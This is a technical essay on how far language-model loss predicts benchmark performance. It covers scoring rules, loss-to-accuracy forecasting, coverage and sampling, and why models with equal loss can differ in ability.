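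The method makes coding scores fairer, and the study used it to show that the scores are logarithmically related to loss. But it doesn't make the losses of base and post-trained models comparable. Xuyang and colleagues applied it to pretrained models, and a few thousand examples probably wouldn't undo extensive reinforcement learning. The examples might also teach some coding, despite the effort to use familiar material. The label "base model" is unreliable too, because some developers mix instructions and answers into the original training text.

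### When the interface hides token probabilities

Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text, sometimes with probabilities for the few most likely tokens. If the real next token isn't on that list, its probability is at most that of the least likely token listed. If that probability is 0.001, the loss on the real token is at least about 10 bits. The tester can therefore calculate a lower bound on the total loss, but not the loss itself.

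If the interface returns only text, a tester can use the Brier score, another proper scoring rule, which can be estimated from samples alone. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document and asks twice, independently, for the next word. The model scores 1 if either answer matches the real word, −1 if the two answers match each other but not the real word, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 2p(y) − Σp(x)², where p(y) is the model's probability for the real word and the sum covers all possible words. Suppose one word is right 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that samples them at those rates averages 0.58, while one that always gives the likelier word averages 0.40.

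*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases a metric called BrierLM on this score, for models that have no token probabilities. The score could also be used on commercial interfaces, but there are practical problems. Guaranteeing a standard error of 0.01 or less takes 20,000 requests, two at each of 10,000 positions. The company must allow sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities, and an assistant may comment on the text instead of continuing it. The result also can't be converted to BPB. The Brier score hardly distinguishes a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.0001, a difference of 6.6 bits in log-loss.

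A company could instead compute the loss itself on text that an outside tester supplies. The tester would have to trust the company's scoring code, and should no longer treat the text as private once the company has it.

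## How far loss predicts benchmark performance

A model that keeps getting better at predicting text must eventually learn about whatever produced that text. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever writes a line only has to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the line is given the product first and has to factor it. There are about 2^159 primes with 50 digits, so the loss on the first prime in a line may be as high as 159 bits for a model that can't factor, and is close to zero for one that can.

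Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. A predictor has to anticipate, from the preceding words, the experimental results that a scientific paper reports and polished paragraphs that may have taken their authors an hour to write. Yudkowsky concludes that nothing in the objective stops a model from surpassing the people who wrote its training text.

This argument seems right, but it applies to nearly perfect prediction. Critics compare prediction to a game of rock paper scissors in which the player sees the opponent's next move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the hint still wins a third of the time, which is no evidence of skill in cryptography. A model with limited capacity will also learn whatever lowers the average loss most for the capacity it uses. If one line of primes appears in every million tokens,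 learning to factor lowers the loss by at most 0.00016 bits per token, out of a total of perhaps three or four bits.

A model also may not do everything it can predict. A model trained on human chess games predicts human moves, including blunders, so it won't necessarily play better than people. But if the game records give the result before the moves, a user can start a record with a win for White, and the model then predicts White's moves in a game that White won.

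### What a fall in loss is worth

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the scaling laws behind the AI boom describe very poor returns. On OpenAI's 2020 curve, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. Ord defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that the compute C needed for accuracy a is

C = k × a^20

for some constant k. By the same measure, the data needed grows as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th. He did not conclude that scaling is pointless, since the practical or financial value of a model may grow much faster than this measure of accuracy.

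The exponent of 20 depends heavily on the choice of measure. A fall from 6 to 3 nats halves the loss but cuts perplexity from 403 to 20. Using one divided by the loss as the measure also ignores the entropy floor. With the constants for the web corpus C4 given earlier, the floor is 1.87 nats, so a model with a loss of 2.56 could not halve its loss with any amount of compute. Halving the part above the floor would take about 51 times as much compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 5.7. That is still a large increase, but far less than the factor of about a million implied by an exponent of 20.

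David Manheim, who works on AI risk, replied to Ord that further improvement would get steeply harder for any predictor, because some text is random and some, like the list of primes, takes far more computation for each further gain. Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment theory, raised a broader objection. He agreed that a model with extremely low loss would be extremely good at mimicking patterns in the world, but said that a moderate fall in loss may or may not bring any ability that people care about. Nobody can say in advance, for example, what loss a model would need to do original research in neuroscience. Demski added that the rumours of an AI slowdown in 2024 mixed up a slower fall in loss, slower progress on other measures, and a feeling that new models were less impressive. Manheim agreed, and was surprised that loss tracks ability as well as it does when developers optimise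 it so heavily.

Demski's objection is the more important one, and it applies to optimists as well as to Ord. A scaling curve for loss can't show whether the returns in ability are good or bad. Researchers have to measure loss and ability in the same models to find that out.

### Comparisons across released models

The best-known comparison is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks. They measured loss in bits per character on text collected in 2023, which was too new for most of the models to have trained on, and computed the correlation between loss and average benchmark score. The correlation is negative because models with lower loss tend to score higher, and −1 would mean that the models lie exactly on a straight line.

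| Ability | Text used to measure loss | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages, 131 million characters | −0.935 |
| Coding | GitHub code, mainly Python, 98 million characters | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers, 101 million characters | −0.953 |
| All three, averaged | All three, averaged | −0.931 |

The design removes several sources of error. All the models were base models, and each saw at most 1,900 tokens of context, which was enough for every benchmark, so longer windows gave no advantage. Scores on individual benchmarks also followed the line fairly well, with correlations from −0.88 for HellaSwag, where the task is to continue an everyday scene sensibly, to −0.95 for the trivia test TriviaQA.

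Huang and colleagues excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the mathematics correlation because they showed signs of contamination on two mathematics benchmarks and also scored above the line. The contamination test used the fifth of the tokens in each test item to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are high, the model has probably seen the item before. The exclusion was reasonable, but it means the figure of −0.953 describes models that passed a contamination check. DeepSeek's coding models also scored consistently above the line. The researchers suspected that these models had trained on private, task-specific data, but kept them in because they had no reliable way to test this.

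Loss correlates more strongly with benchmark scores when the text it is measured on matches the ability being tested. The correlation was only −0.62 between loss on general web pages and mathematics scores, and −0.83 between loss on Python code and knowledge scores. When models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, their scores had a correlation of −0.93 with loss on code and mathematics papers combined, but only −0.73 with loss on code alone and −0.79 with loss on papers alone.

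The strong correlation of −0.93 comes from models that range from about 6 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and almost any sensible measure of quality would separate the extremes of that range. The correlation is of little help in choosing between similar models, which is the choice developers usually face. Models typically missed the fitted line by 3.1 points, which, given the correlation, implies that average scores had a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Among models whose losses are spread a quarter as widely, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would fall to about −0.54. If the line predicts that one of two models will lead by 2 points, that model will lead only about two times in three.

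Averaging several benchmarks also hides strengths and weaknesses that cancel out. The correlation doesn't show that lowering loss raises scores. A developer with more money can afford a larger model, cleaner data and more training text that resembles the benchmarks, all of which may improve both loss and scores. The 31 models come from a few families, so they are not 31 independent pieces of evidence.

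Xuyang and colleagues repeated the analysis on coding models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They found no clear relation between loss and the scores that developers had published for newer models on the old Python benchmarks. They then built a broader test covering several programming languages and four kinds of task (writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code), and gave every model the short training in answer formats described in the previous section. On this test, the logarithm of the overall score had a correlation of −0.956 with bits per character. The typical error of this fit was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line, but the two errors are only loosely comparable because one seems to be in logarithmic units and the other in units of score.

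When the logarithm of the score is linear in loss, each equal fall in loss multiplies the score by the same factor. If a fall of 0.05 bits per character raises a score from 20% to 25%, the next fall of 0.05 raises it to about 31%, while a straight line would predict 30%. Over a narrow range, nobody could tell the exponential from the straight line. Neither can hold everywhere, because scores can't exceed 100%. Both probably describe parts of an S-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially at the bottom, is nearly straight in the middle and levels off at the top.

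Scores on individual tasks fitted this curve noticeably worse than the overall score did. Code repair scores were noisy because the test was short and difficult, and scores on the database language SQL fitted poorly, probably because the models had trained mostly on Python. On one multilingual benchmark, some Qwen models fell to single-digit scores because they kept writing meaningless text after their answers. Xuyang and colleagues consider the fit too imprecise to calculate a model's coding ability from its loss.

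Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025) used compression in *Information Capacity* to compare how efficiently 52 models use computation. The ranking of model families changed a lot depending on the text. Meta's Llama 3 came third of 11 on English PDFs and last on Chinese educational pages, while Qwen3 came eighth on the PDFs and first on code. Llama 3 came second on code, but that result is doubtful because GPT-4o and a Llama 3 model wrote the code.

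### Forecasting in two steps

Comparing finished models doesn't help a developer who wants to know a model's scores before paying to train it. The usual method is to train small models, use them to forecast the large model's loss, and convert that loss into a benchmark score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give the clearest account. Their measure of loss is the task loss: the model's loss on the correct answer to a benchmark question, in bits per byte. They forecast it from the number of parameters N and training tokens D with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, fitted to the task loss L. They then convert it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid,

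accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest score the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss at its midpoint, and k sets its steepness. (The paper writes k with the opposite sign.)

As an example with invented constants, suppose that on a test with four answer choices, small models give L = 0.55 + 60/N^0.3 + 80/D^0.3 and accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 0.70))).

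| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest trained | 190 million | 3.8 billion | 0.854 | 38% |
| Largest trained | 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.691 | 64% |
| Forecast | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 0.630 | 75% |

An error in predicted loss affects the accuracy forecast most where the curve is steepest. If the large model's loss is 0.66 instead of the predicted 0.63, its accuracy will be 70%, five points below the forecast. At a loss of 1.1, near the bottom of the curve, the same error of 0.03 changes accuracy by only 0.3 points.

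Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models of about these sizes and used around 1,400 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) to fit the sigmoid. This took 1% of the compute needed for the two models they wanted to forecast, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the size of the error as a percentage of the actual accuracy:

| Benchmark | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
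| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points, which is good for so little compute. On the two ARC tests, the formula predicted too high a task loss and therefore too low a score. Forecasts based on loss on ordinary C4 text were much more accurate there, with an error of 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, but they were less accurate on MMLU. A forecast has to be made before the result is known, so forecasters can't choose whichever kind of loss turns out to work better.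 Tasks whose loss fluctuated more between a small model's last ten checkpoints tended to have larger forecasting errors, and this fluctuation could be measured in advance.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for leaving out the loss, because errors from the two steps compound. They rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, call the result Q, and fit

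−log Q = A/C^α

where C is the training compute. If Q is 50% and α is 0.2, ten times the compute raises Q to 65%. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and forecast 12 benchmarks for the largest runs, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The worst case was GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points.

This doesn't show that the direct method is better in general. Krajewski and colleagues forecast models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those they fitted. Bhagia and colleagues forecast models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model, and a one-step method they tried missed by more than 30 points on average. The direct formula also assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters (a longer version drops this assumption), and Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points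 above guessing. The direct method is probably the simpler and safer choice for a modest increase in compute on a benchmark where small models already make progress.

### When the small models score near zero

Hard benchmarks provide too little information for either method. At the bottom of the sigmoid, the part of accuracy above guessing is almost exactly a × e^(kL₀) × e^(−kL). Scores there can determine k and the product a × e^(kL₀), but not a and L₀ separately. A curve that levels off at 40% fits them as well as one that levels off at 90%. This probably explains much of the instability that *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) mentions, where the fitted sigmoid depends on the fitting program's starting values.

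van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested the two-step method on Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. The largest solves 25.9% of their GSM8K problems, while models below 10^22 operations solve almost none. When they fitted both steps to the smaller models only, the forecast was practically a flat line at zero, with an error of 16 to 24 percentage points.

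Marin, the project that released Delphi, fits the sigmoid to other developers' models instead, as its model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* explains. Those models already score well, so the sigmoid can be fitted reliably. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that small errors in the largest Delphi model's extrapolated loss, measured in bits per byte, then caused large errors in its predicted score, because the model lies near the steepest part of the curve. A developer training the world's strongest model also has no stronger models to fit the sigmoid to.

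One study made the benchmark easier by degrees, either by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token. Small models then scored above zero, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fitted one formula to compute and help together, then set the help to zero to predict the unaided score. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points, while a standard fit of score against compute was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

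The kind of help matters. Partial solutions work because a better model can do more with them. A control that instead returned the right answer some fraction of the time also raised scores smoothly, but it raised them equally for every model that scores zero without help, so it can't distinguish a model that is close to succeeding from one that is far from it. The partial-solution method needs correct solutions to every problem, and so far the evidence for it comes from three benchmarks. It doesn't use loss, which suggests that the best forecast of performance on a hard test may come from easier versions of the same test.

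### How many tasks follow a simple trend

The benchmarks in forecasting papers are often ones that behave well. Bhagia and colleagues, for example, left two out of their main results because they were noisy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable forecasts. They checked whether the score y followed

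y = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the validation loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did so closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, fluctuated too much to fit, or showed no trend.

This figure is a useful warning, but it doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are unpredictable. A task with an abrupt rise (discussed in a later section) fails this test but might fit a sigmoid once enough models are past the rise. Some trends that look flat are also artefacts of the experiment. The yes-or-no test BoolQ showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but it did in a set with a wider range of losses. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Three of the ten tasks that appeared in both studies behaved differently,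 so anyone who relies on such a trend should check it in their own setup.

The choice of validation text can reverse a conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another public collection, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, RedPajama looked better than C4 when they measured loss on C4 and worse when they measured it on code. A plausible reason is that RedPajama contains code, so models trained on it predict code well without necessarily being better at everyday reasoning.

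Poor tuning of small models can make forecasts of loss itself unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters while varying settings such as the learning rate. They could not fit a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, so four tries have a 28% chance of including one. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did, which raises the chance to 73%. A developer who tries only a few combinations at every size will therefore make small models look worse than they are and exaggerate the benefit of scale.

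### How training data changes the relation

Many of these failures come from the assumption that loss on one text reveals loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that the two do have a simple relation when the training data stays the same. If a model's loss is Lₓ on one text and L_y on another, then approximately

L_y = K × (Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

where Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach on the two texts, and K and κ are fitted constants. The part of the loss above one floor is thus a power of the part above the other.

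Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study what changes this curve. They varied one thing at a time and compared loss on web text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from a corpus moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture had little effect, even between transformers and Mamba, which are quite different kinds of network. Model size, context length and optimiser settings hardly mattered.

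Suppose two models in the invented example above have the same loss on web text, but their training data gives them task losses of 0.80 and 0.72. Their accuracies are then 45% and 59%. A developer can reasonably use web loss to choose between architectures, but not between training corpora. This advice is limited because Mayilvahanan and colleagues used loss on correct answers as a stand-in for performance. That loss can fall while a model still scores no better than chance, as happened with their Mamba model on ARC-Challenge.

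Lourie and colleagues (2026) call the underlying idea the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. They mostly assume this, so their paper adds little independent support. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence for it. Its models had 14 to 600 million parameters, and some trained repeatedly on the same text while others trained on paraphrases of it. On each task, all the models fell on a single curve of score against validation loss. The relation apparently still holds when the training data changes somewhat, at least in small models. The next section covers experiments that find differences between models with the same loss.

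Several recent methods use more than one average loss. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models and tracked the gaps between their losses on different kinds of text, because a smooth overall average can hide gaps that widen or narrow with scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) needed losses on more than 200 validation sets to predict benchmark scores accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small network to forecast a model's scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Such methods can detect improvement on the few tokens that matter for a task, which an average over all text would hide. But they fit many more constants, so they need more evidence that they work on models unlike those used to fit them.

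All of this concerns base models, and post-training can change scores a lot without changing pretraining compute. When van Adrichem and colleagues plotted bits per byte against size for four families of post-trained models, the trend was too irregular for the two-step method. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore uses results from thousands of released models to estimate the best score attainable after post-training for a given pretraining compute budget. This estimate is more useful for someone planning an assistant, but it depends on what developers have achieved so far. A better post-training method could raise the attainable score without changing the base model's loss.

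## Why models with the same loss can differ in ability

Models that reach the same loss on the same training data usually have similar abilities, but they may differ for three reasons. Log-loss is an average over all tokens, so a rarely needed skill hardly affects it. It also depends on how confident a model is, not only on whether its most likely answer is right. Finally, it depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, so two networks with very different parameters can fit a text equally well, and later training may improve one more than the other.

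### Rare skills

Suppose a skill affects only one token in 10,000, such as the digit that completes a sum. If a model's probability for that token rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on the token falls by ln 9, or 2.2 nats, but the mean loss falls by only 0.00022 nats. With the tokenizers of the late Parameter Golf entries, that is about 0.0001 BPB. Six runs of one method in that contest differed by up to 0.0024 BPB, so the improvement would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

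A user would notice the improvement immediately, because if solving a problem depends on getting five such tokens right, the chance of success rises from 1 in 100,000 to 59%. A model can also lose the ability to add and still have exactly the same loss, if it makes up the 0.00022 nats by predicting commas slightly better.

Measuring loss on text where the skill matters largely solves this problem, which is why Bhagia and colleagues used loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. But the tester has to know in advance which skill to look for.

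### Accuracy and confidence

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a classifier that chooses between two answers and always has the same confidence c in its choice. If its accuracy is a, its log-loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Some values of this formula show how accuracy and loss can disagree:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-loss in nats |
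|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 92% | 0.99 | 0.378 |
| 92% | 0.92 | 0.279 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 |

A classifier with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.90 has a lower loss than one with 92% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99, so someone choosing by loss would pick the less accurate classifier. The loss on a wrong answer is 4.6 nats at a confidence of 0.99, compared with 2.3 at 0.90. At a confidence of 0.99, a classifier needs 93.1% accuracy to match the first classifier's loss.

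Log-loss penalises a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, as a proper scoring rule should. Veličković and colleagues' conclusion that perplexity is inherently skewed towards less confident predictors seems too strong, because in the last two rows of the table the more confident classifier has the lower loss, although it is wrong twice as often. Lowering the confidence of the classifier with 92% accuracy to 0.92 gives it the lowest loss in the table. A tester who cares only about the chosen answers can therefore correct each model's confidence before comparing losses, as described earlier for post-trained models.

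This correction has to be fitted on suitable text, and a model's confidence may not suit unfamiliar material. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and tested it every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training. On new strings of the same lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy (as an F1 score) had a correlation of −0.94, so loss was a good guide to the best version. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident. Transformers generalise poorly to longer strings on this task, so some of the differences in accuracy may be noise, but choosing a version by its loss would not have helped.

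### A proof about copying

The same researchers prove that a Transformer which copies some long strings confidently must fail to copy others, and that these failures can barely affect its perplexity. The task is to read a string of bits and a stop symbol, then write the string out again. Suppose the model can copy every beginning of some infinite string. By an earlier theorem of Pasten and colleagues, two inputs of equal length with the same last symbol give nearly the same output if they differ in a small enough share of their symbols. Changing one bit of a long enough beginning changes only a tiny share of it, so the model writes the original string again and gets the changed bit wrong.

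If a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each bit of a 1,000-bit string, its loss on that string is 0.0010 nats per bit. If one bit is changed, the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats and the loss on the other 999 stays about the same, so the average rises to 0.0079. For a 100,000-bit string with one changed bit, the average would be 0.0011. If the model is completely certain of the original string, the average loss on the miscopied strings tends to zero as they get longer. The average training gradient from these strings also shrinks, so further training does little to correct the mistake.

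The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, and its position embeddings satisfy a mathematical condition called compactness. Most embeddings in current use do, including the popular RoPE.
- At each step the model writes the likeliest token (greedy decoding).
- It gives every correct bit of the original string a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin.
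- No probability falls below some small positive floor.
- The context for each prediction is the model's own earlier output, whereas an ordinary held-out loss uses the correct text.

Random sampling only partly changes this result. A model that gives each correct bit a probability of 0.999 copies all 1,000 bits correctly only 37% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it must give each correct bit a probability of about 0.99999. If the string is long enough for the theorem to apply, a model with probabilities that high is also likely to write the original string when it should write the changed one.

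Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. They compared a string of all zeros with a string of zeros ending in a single 1. As the strings grew, the losses on the two converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

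The theorem guarantees that such failures exist, but not that they are common in ordinary text. The length at which they begin depends on the model and could exceed any realistic prompt. The theorem is most relevant to tasks where one wrong symbol ruins the result, such as copying a long cryptographic key.

### Long documents

Averaging is particularly harmful in tests of whether a model uses all of a long document. Suppose a 30,000-token contract names a guarantor on its first page and again on its last, and the name takes five tokens. On the last page, a model that uses the whole contract might give each of those tokens a probability of 0.9, while a model that uses only the last few pages gives each 0.01. Their losses on the name differ by 22.5 nats in total, but by only 0.00075 nats per token when averaged over the contract. Almost everything else on the last page is about as easy to predict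 without the first page.

Veličković and colleagues cite several studies that found this in practice. Gelberg and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can keep a low perplexity even when they cannot access the information they need. Two studies from 2024 found that models often failed to retrieve facts from the middle of a long prompt, despite low perplexity on the same documents.

Researchers disagree about why models with the same loss can differ in ability. Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to averaging the loss over all tokens, and propose LongPPL, a measure that covers far fewer of them. Veličković and colleagues agree but think the logarithm also contributes, because of its effect on confident models. For long documents, averaging alone seems enough to explain the difference.

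A tester can calculate the loss on each token twice, once with the whole document as context and once with only the last thousand tokens, and then average over the tokens where the two losses differ a lot. A separate model should pick those tokens. If each model under test picked its own, a model that did not use distant text would leave out the tokens it fails on.

### Whether sampling can find a good answer

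Many current systems sample several answers and use a program to choose the best one, and reinforcement learning also starts from the correct answers a model samples. In both cases, a good answer doesn't have to be the most likely one, but it must be likely enough to appear among the samples. Two hypothetical models show how a model with lower loss can be worse at producing such answers. In this example, each problem has one correct answer, and loss is measured on the whole answer.

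| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 5% on every problem | 90% on nine problems in ten, one in a billion on the others |
| Mean loss in nats | 3.00 | 2.17 |
| Problems solved with 1 sample | 5% | 81% |
| Problems solved with 10 samples | 40% | 90% |
| Problems solved with 100 samples | 99.4% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and solves far more problems with one sample, but with 100 samples Model A solves almost all of them, while B still fails on a tenth.

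Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this idea precise. Let p(y) be the probability of a response y in the data and q(y) its probability under the model. Then

Cov(N) = the probability, for y drawn from p, that p(y)/q(y) ≥ N

Cov(N) is the share of responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability, so a small value is good. In the example, Cov(100) is 0 for model A and 10% for model B. Chen and colleagues prove that choosing the best of about N samples works well if and only if Cov(N) is small.

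The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the part of the loss above the entropy floor, is the mean of log(p/q). Coverage depends on how often that quantity is large. A mean limits how often large values occur, but only loosely:

Cov(N) ≤ divergence / (ln N − 1)

A low loss per token does not guarantee coverage, because the divergence in this bound is for the whole response and usually grows with length. A model whose loss is 0.01 nats per token above the floor has a divergence of 10 nats on a 1,000-token answer. For the bound to guarantee that this model misses at most 10% of responses, a developer would need to draw about 10^44 samples.

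Next-token training nevertheless tends to produce good coverage. If a response has a true probability of 0.001, there is a 61% chance that it never occurs in 500 training examples. The best-fitting model then gives it a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss on new data infinite. But the model covers everything else, so it misses only 0.1% of responses. Chen and colleagues generalise this example to show that coverage can improve faster than the divergence as training data grows, and that for simple classes of model, the rate at which coverage improves hardly depends on response length.

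Their main theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Applying the theorem to a task also requires assuming that the data contains good answers reasonably often. They analysed gradient descent only for a simplified linear model. In that model, ordinary gradient descent could give poor coverage on long sequences, and rescaling the gradients corrected this.

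They also trained networks on a reasoning task about graphs. The divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well for small numbers of samples, and coverage was the better predictor for large numbers. Coverage is harder to use on real text, because nobody knows the true probability of a response. A developer can instead sample answers to test problems and count how many problems the model solves at least once, a score called pass@k.

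Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained Transformers to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples worked through the string bit by bit before answering, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned the bit-by-bit method perfectly but could only guess when answering directly. They used each form as often as it appeared in the training data, so sampled answers were right 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5% of the time. With greedy decoding, the same models were right only half the time. After a short period of reinforcement learning, they were always right.

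A worked answer always begins with the first bit of the string, and a guess begins with the same bit half the time. After that bit, the model's probabilities of continuing and stopping are in the ratio 0.25 to 0.375, so greedy decoding stops. In general, greedy decoding produces worked answers only if their share s exceeds (1 − s)/2, so s must exceed one third. This matches the threshold the researchers found.

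Two models that write worked answers 32% and 35% of the time would differ in loss by at most about 0.002 nats per answer. But with greedy decoding, one would be right half the time and the other would be right every time.

### Equal fit with different parameters

Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and outputs their product. If the correct output is 1, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both have zero loss, but they respond differently to further training. If the correct output changes to 2 and the network takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error with a learning rate of 0.05, the output moves to 1.21 from the first setting and to 11.01 from the second.

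The loss surface does curve differently around the two solutions. A common measure of curvature is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. The sum is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1, so small changes to the parameters raise the loss much less at the first, flatter solution.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for the same effect in language models. They generated the training text with programs whose true output probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the entropy floor exactly. It was 3.196 nats for text from a random grammar, 3.758 for text from a simple statistical process with hidden states, and 1.865 for text written by a language model with a reduced vocabulary. They trained models until the loss nearly reached the floor, then tested them on classification tasks by either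 fine-tuning the whole network or training only a simple classifier on its internal representations.

Three changes affected performance on the tasks while the loss stayed practically the same. Models kept improving when training continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Models did worse when the researchers added a training objective designed to harm later performance without raising the loss. Among models with equal loss, those at flatter solutions generally did better. Liu and colleagues also proved that standard training on small random batches favours flatter solutions.

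The experiment shows that models with the same loss can have representations that differ in usefulness. But most of the models predicted hidden words in the middle of a sentence rather than the next token, and no model of real text is known to be as close to the lowest possible loss as these were. Other work has to establish how large the effect is in ordinary language models.

### Training for longer

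Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a base model can keep improving while the assistant built from it gets worse. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a set of conversations. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version trained on 2.3 trillion on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the version trained on 1.5 trillion, although it had scored highest of the three before fine-tuning.

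These versions came from a single training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in more than the amount of text they were trained on. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. With more training, the perplexity after adding noise fell at first, because the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, and then rose as the added sensitivity outweighed the improvement.

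Fine-tuning had a similar effect. A lower learning rate limits the damage, but it can also stop the model from learning the new task. Even with the learning rate that worked best on each new task, the longest-trained models had worse perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks. They also did worse on the new task itself in two cases, one of which was among the tasks just listed.

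One explanation comes from a simplified linear network that learns the features of its training data one at a time, strongest first. Fine-tuning changes only the features the network has already learned. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 reduces the squared error on the original data by 0.5², or 0.25. If the fine-tuning task needs the same feature at a strength of 1.2, fine-tuning moves it there and leaves an error of 0.7², or 0.49, on the original data. If training had stopped before the network learned the feature, that error would have been 0.25. In this model, longer training becomes harmful only when the new task differs enough from the old one.

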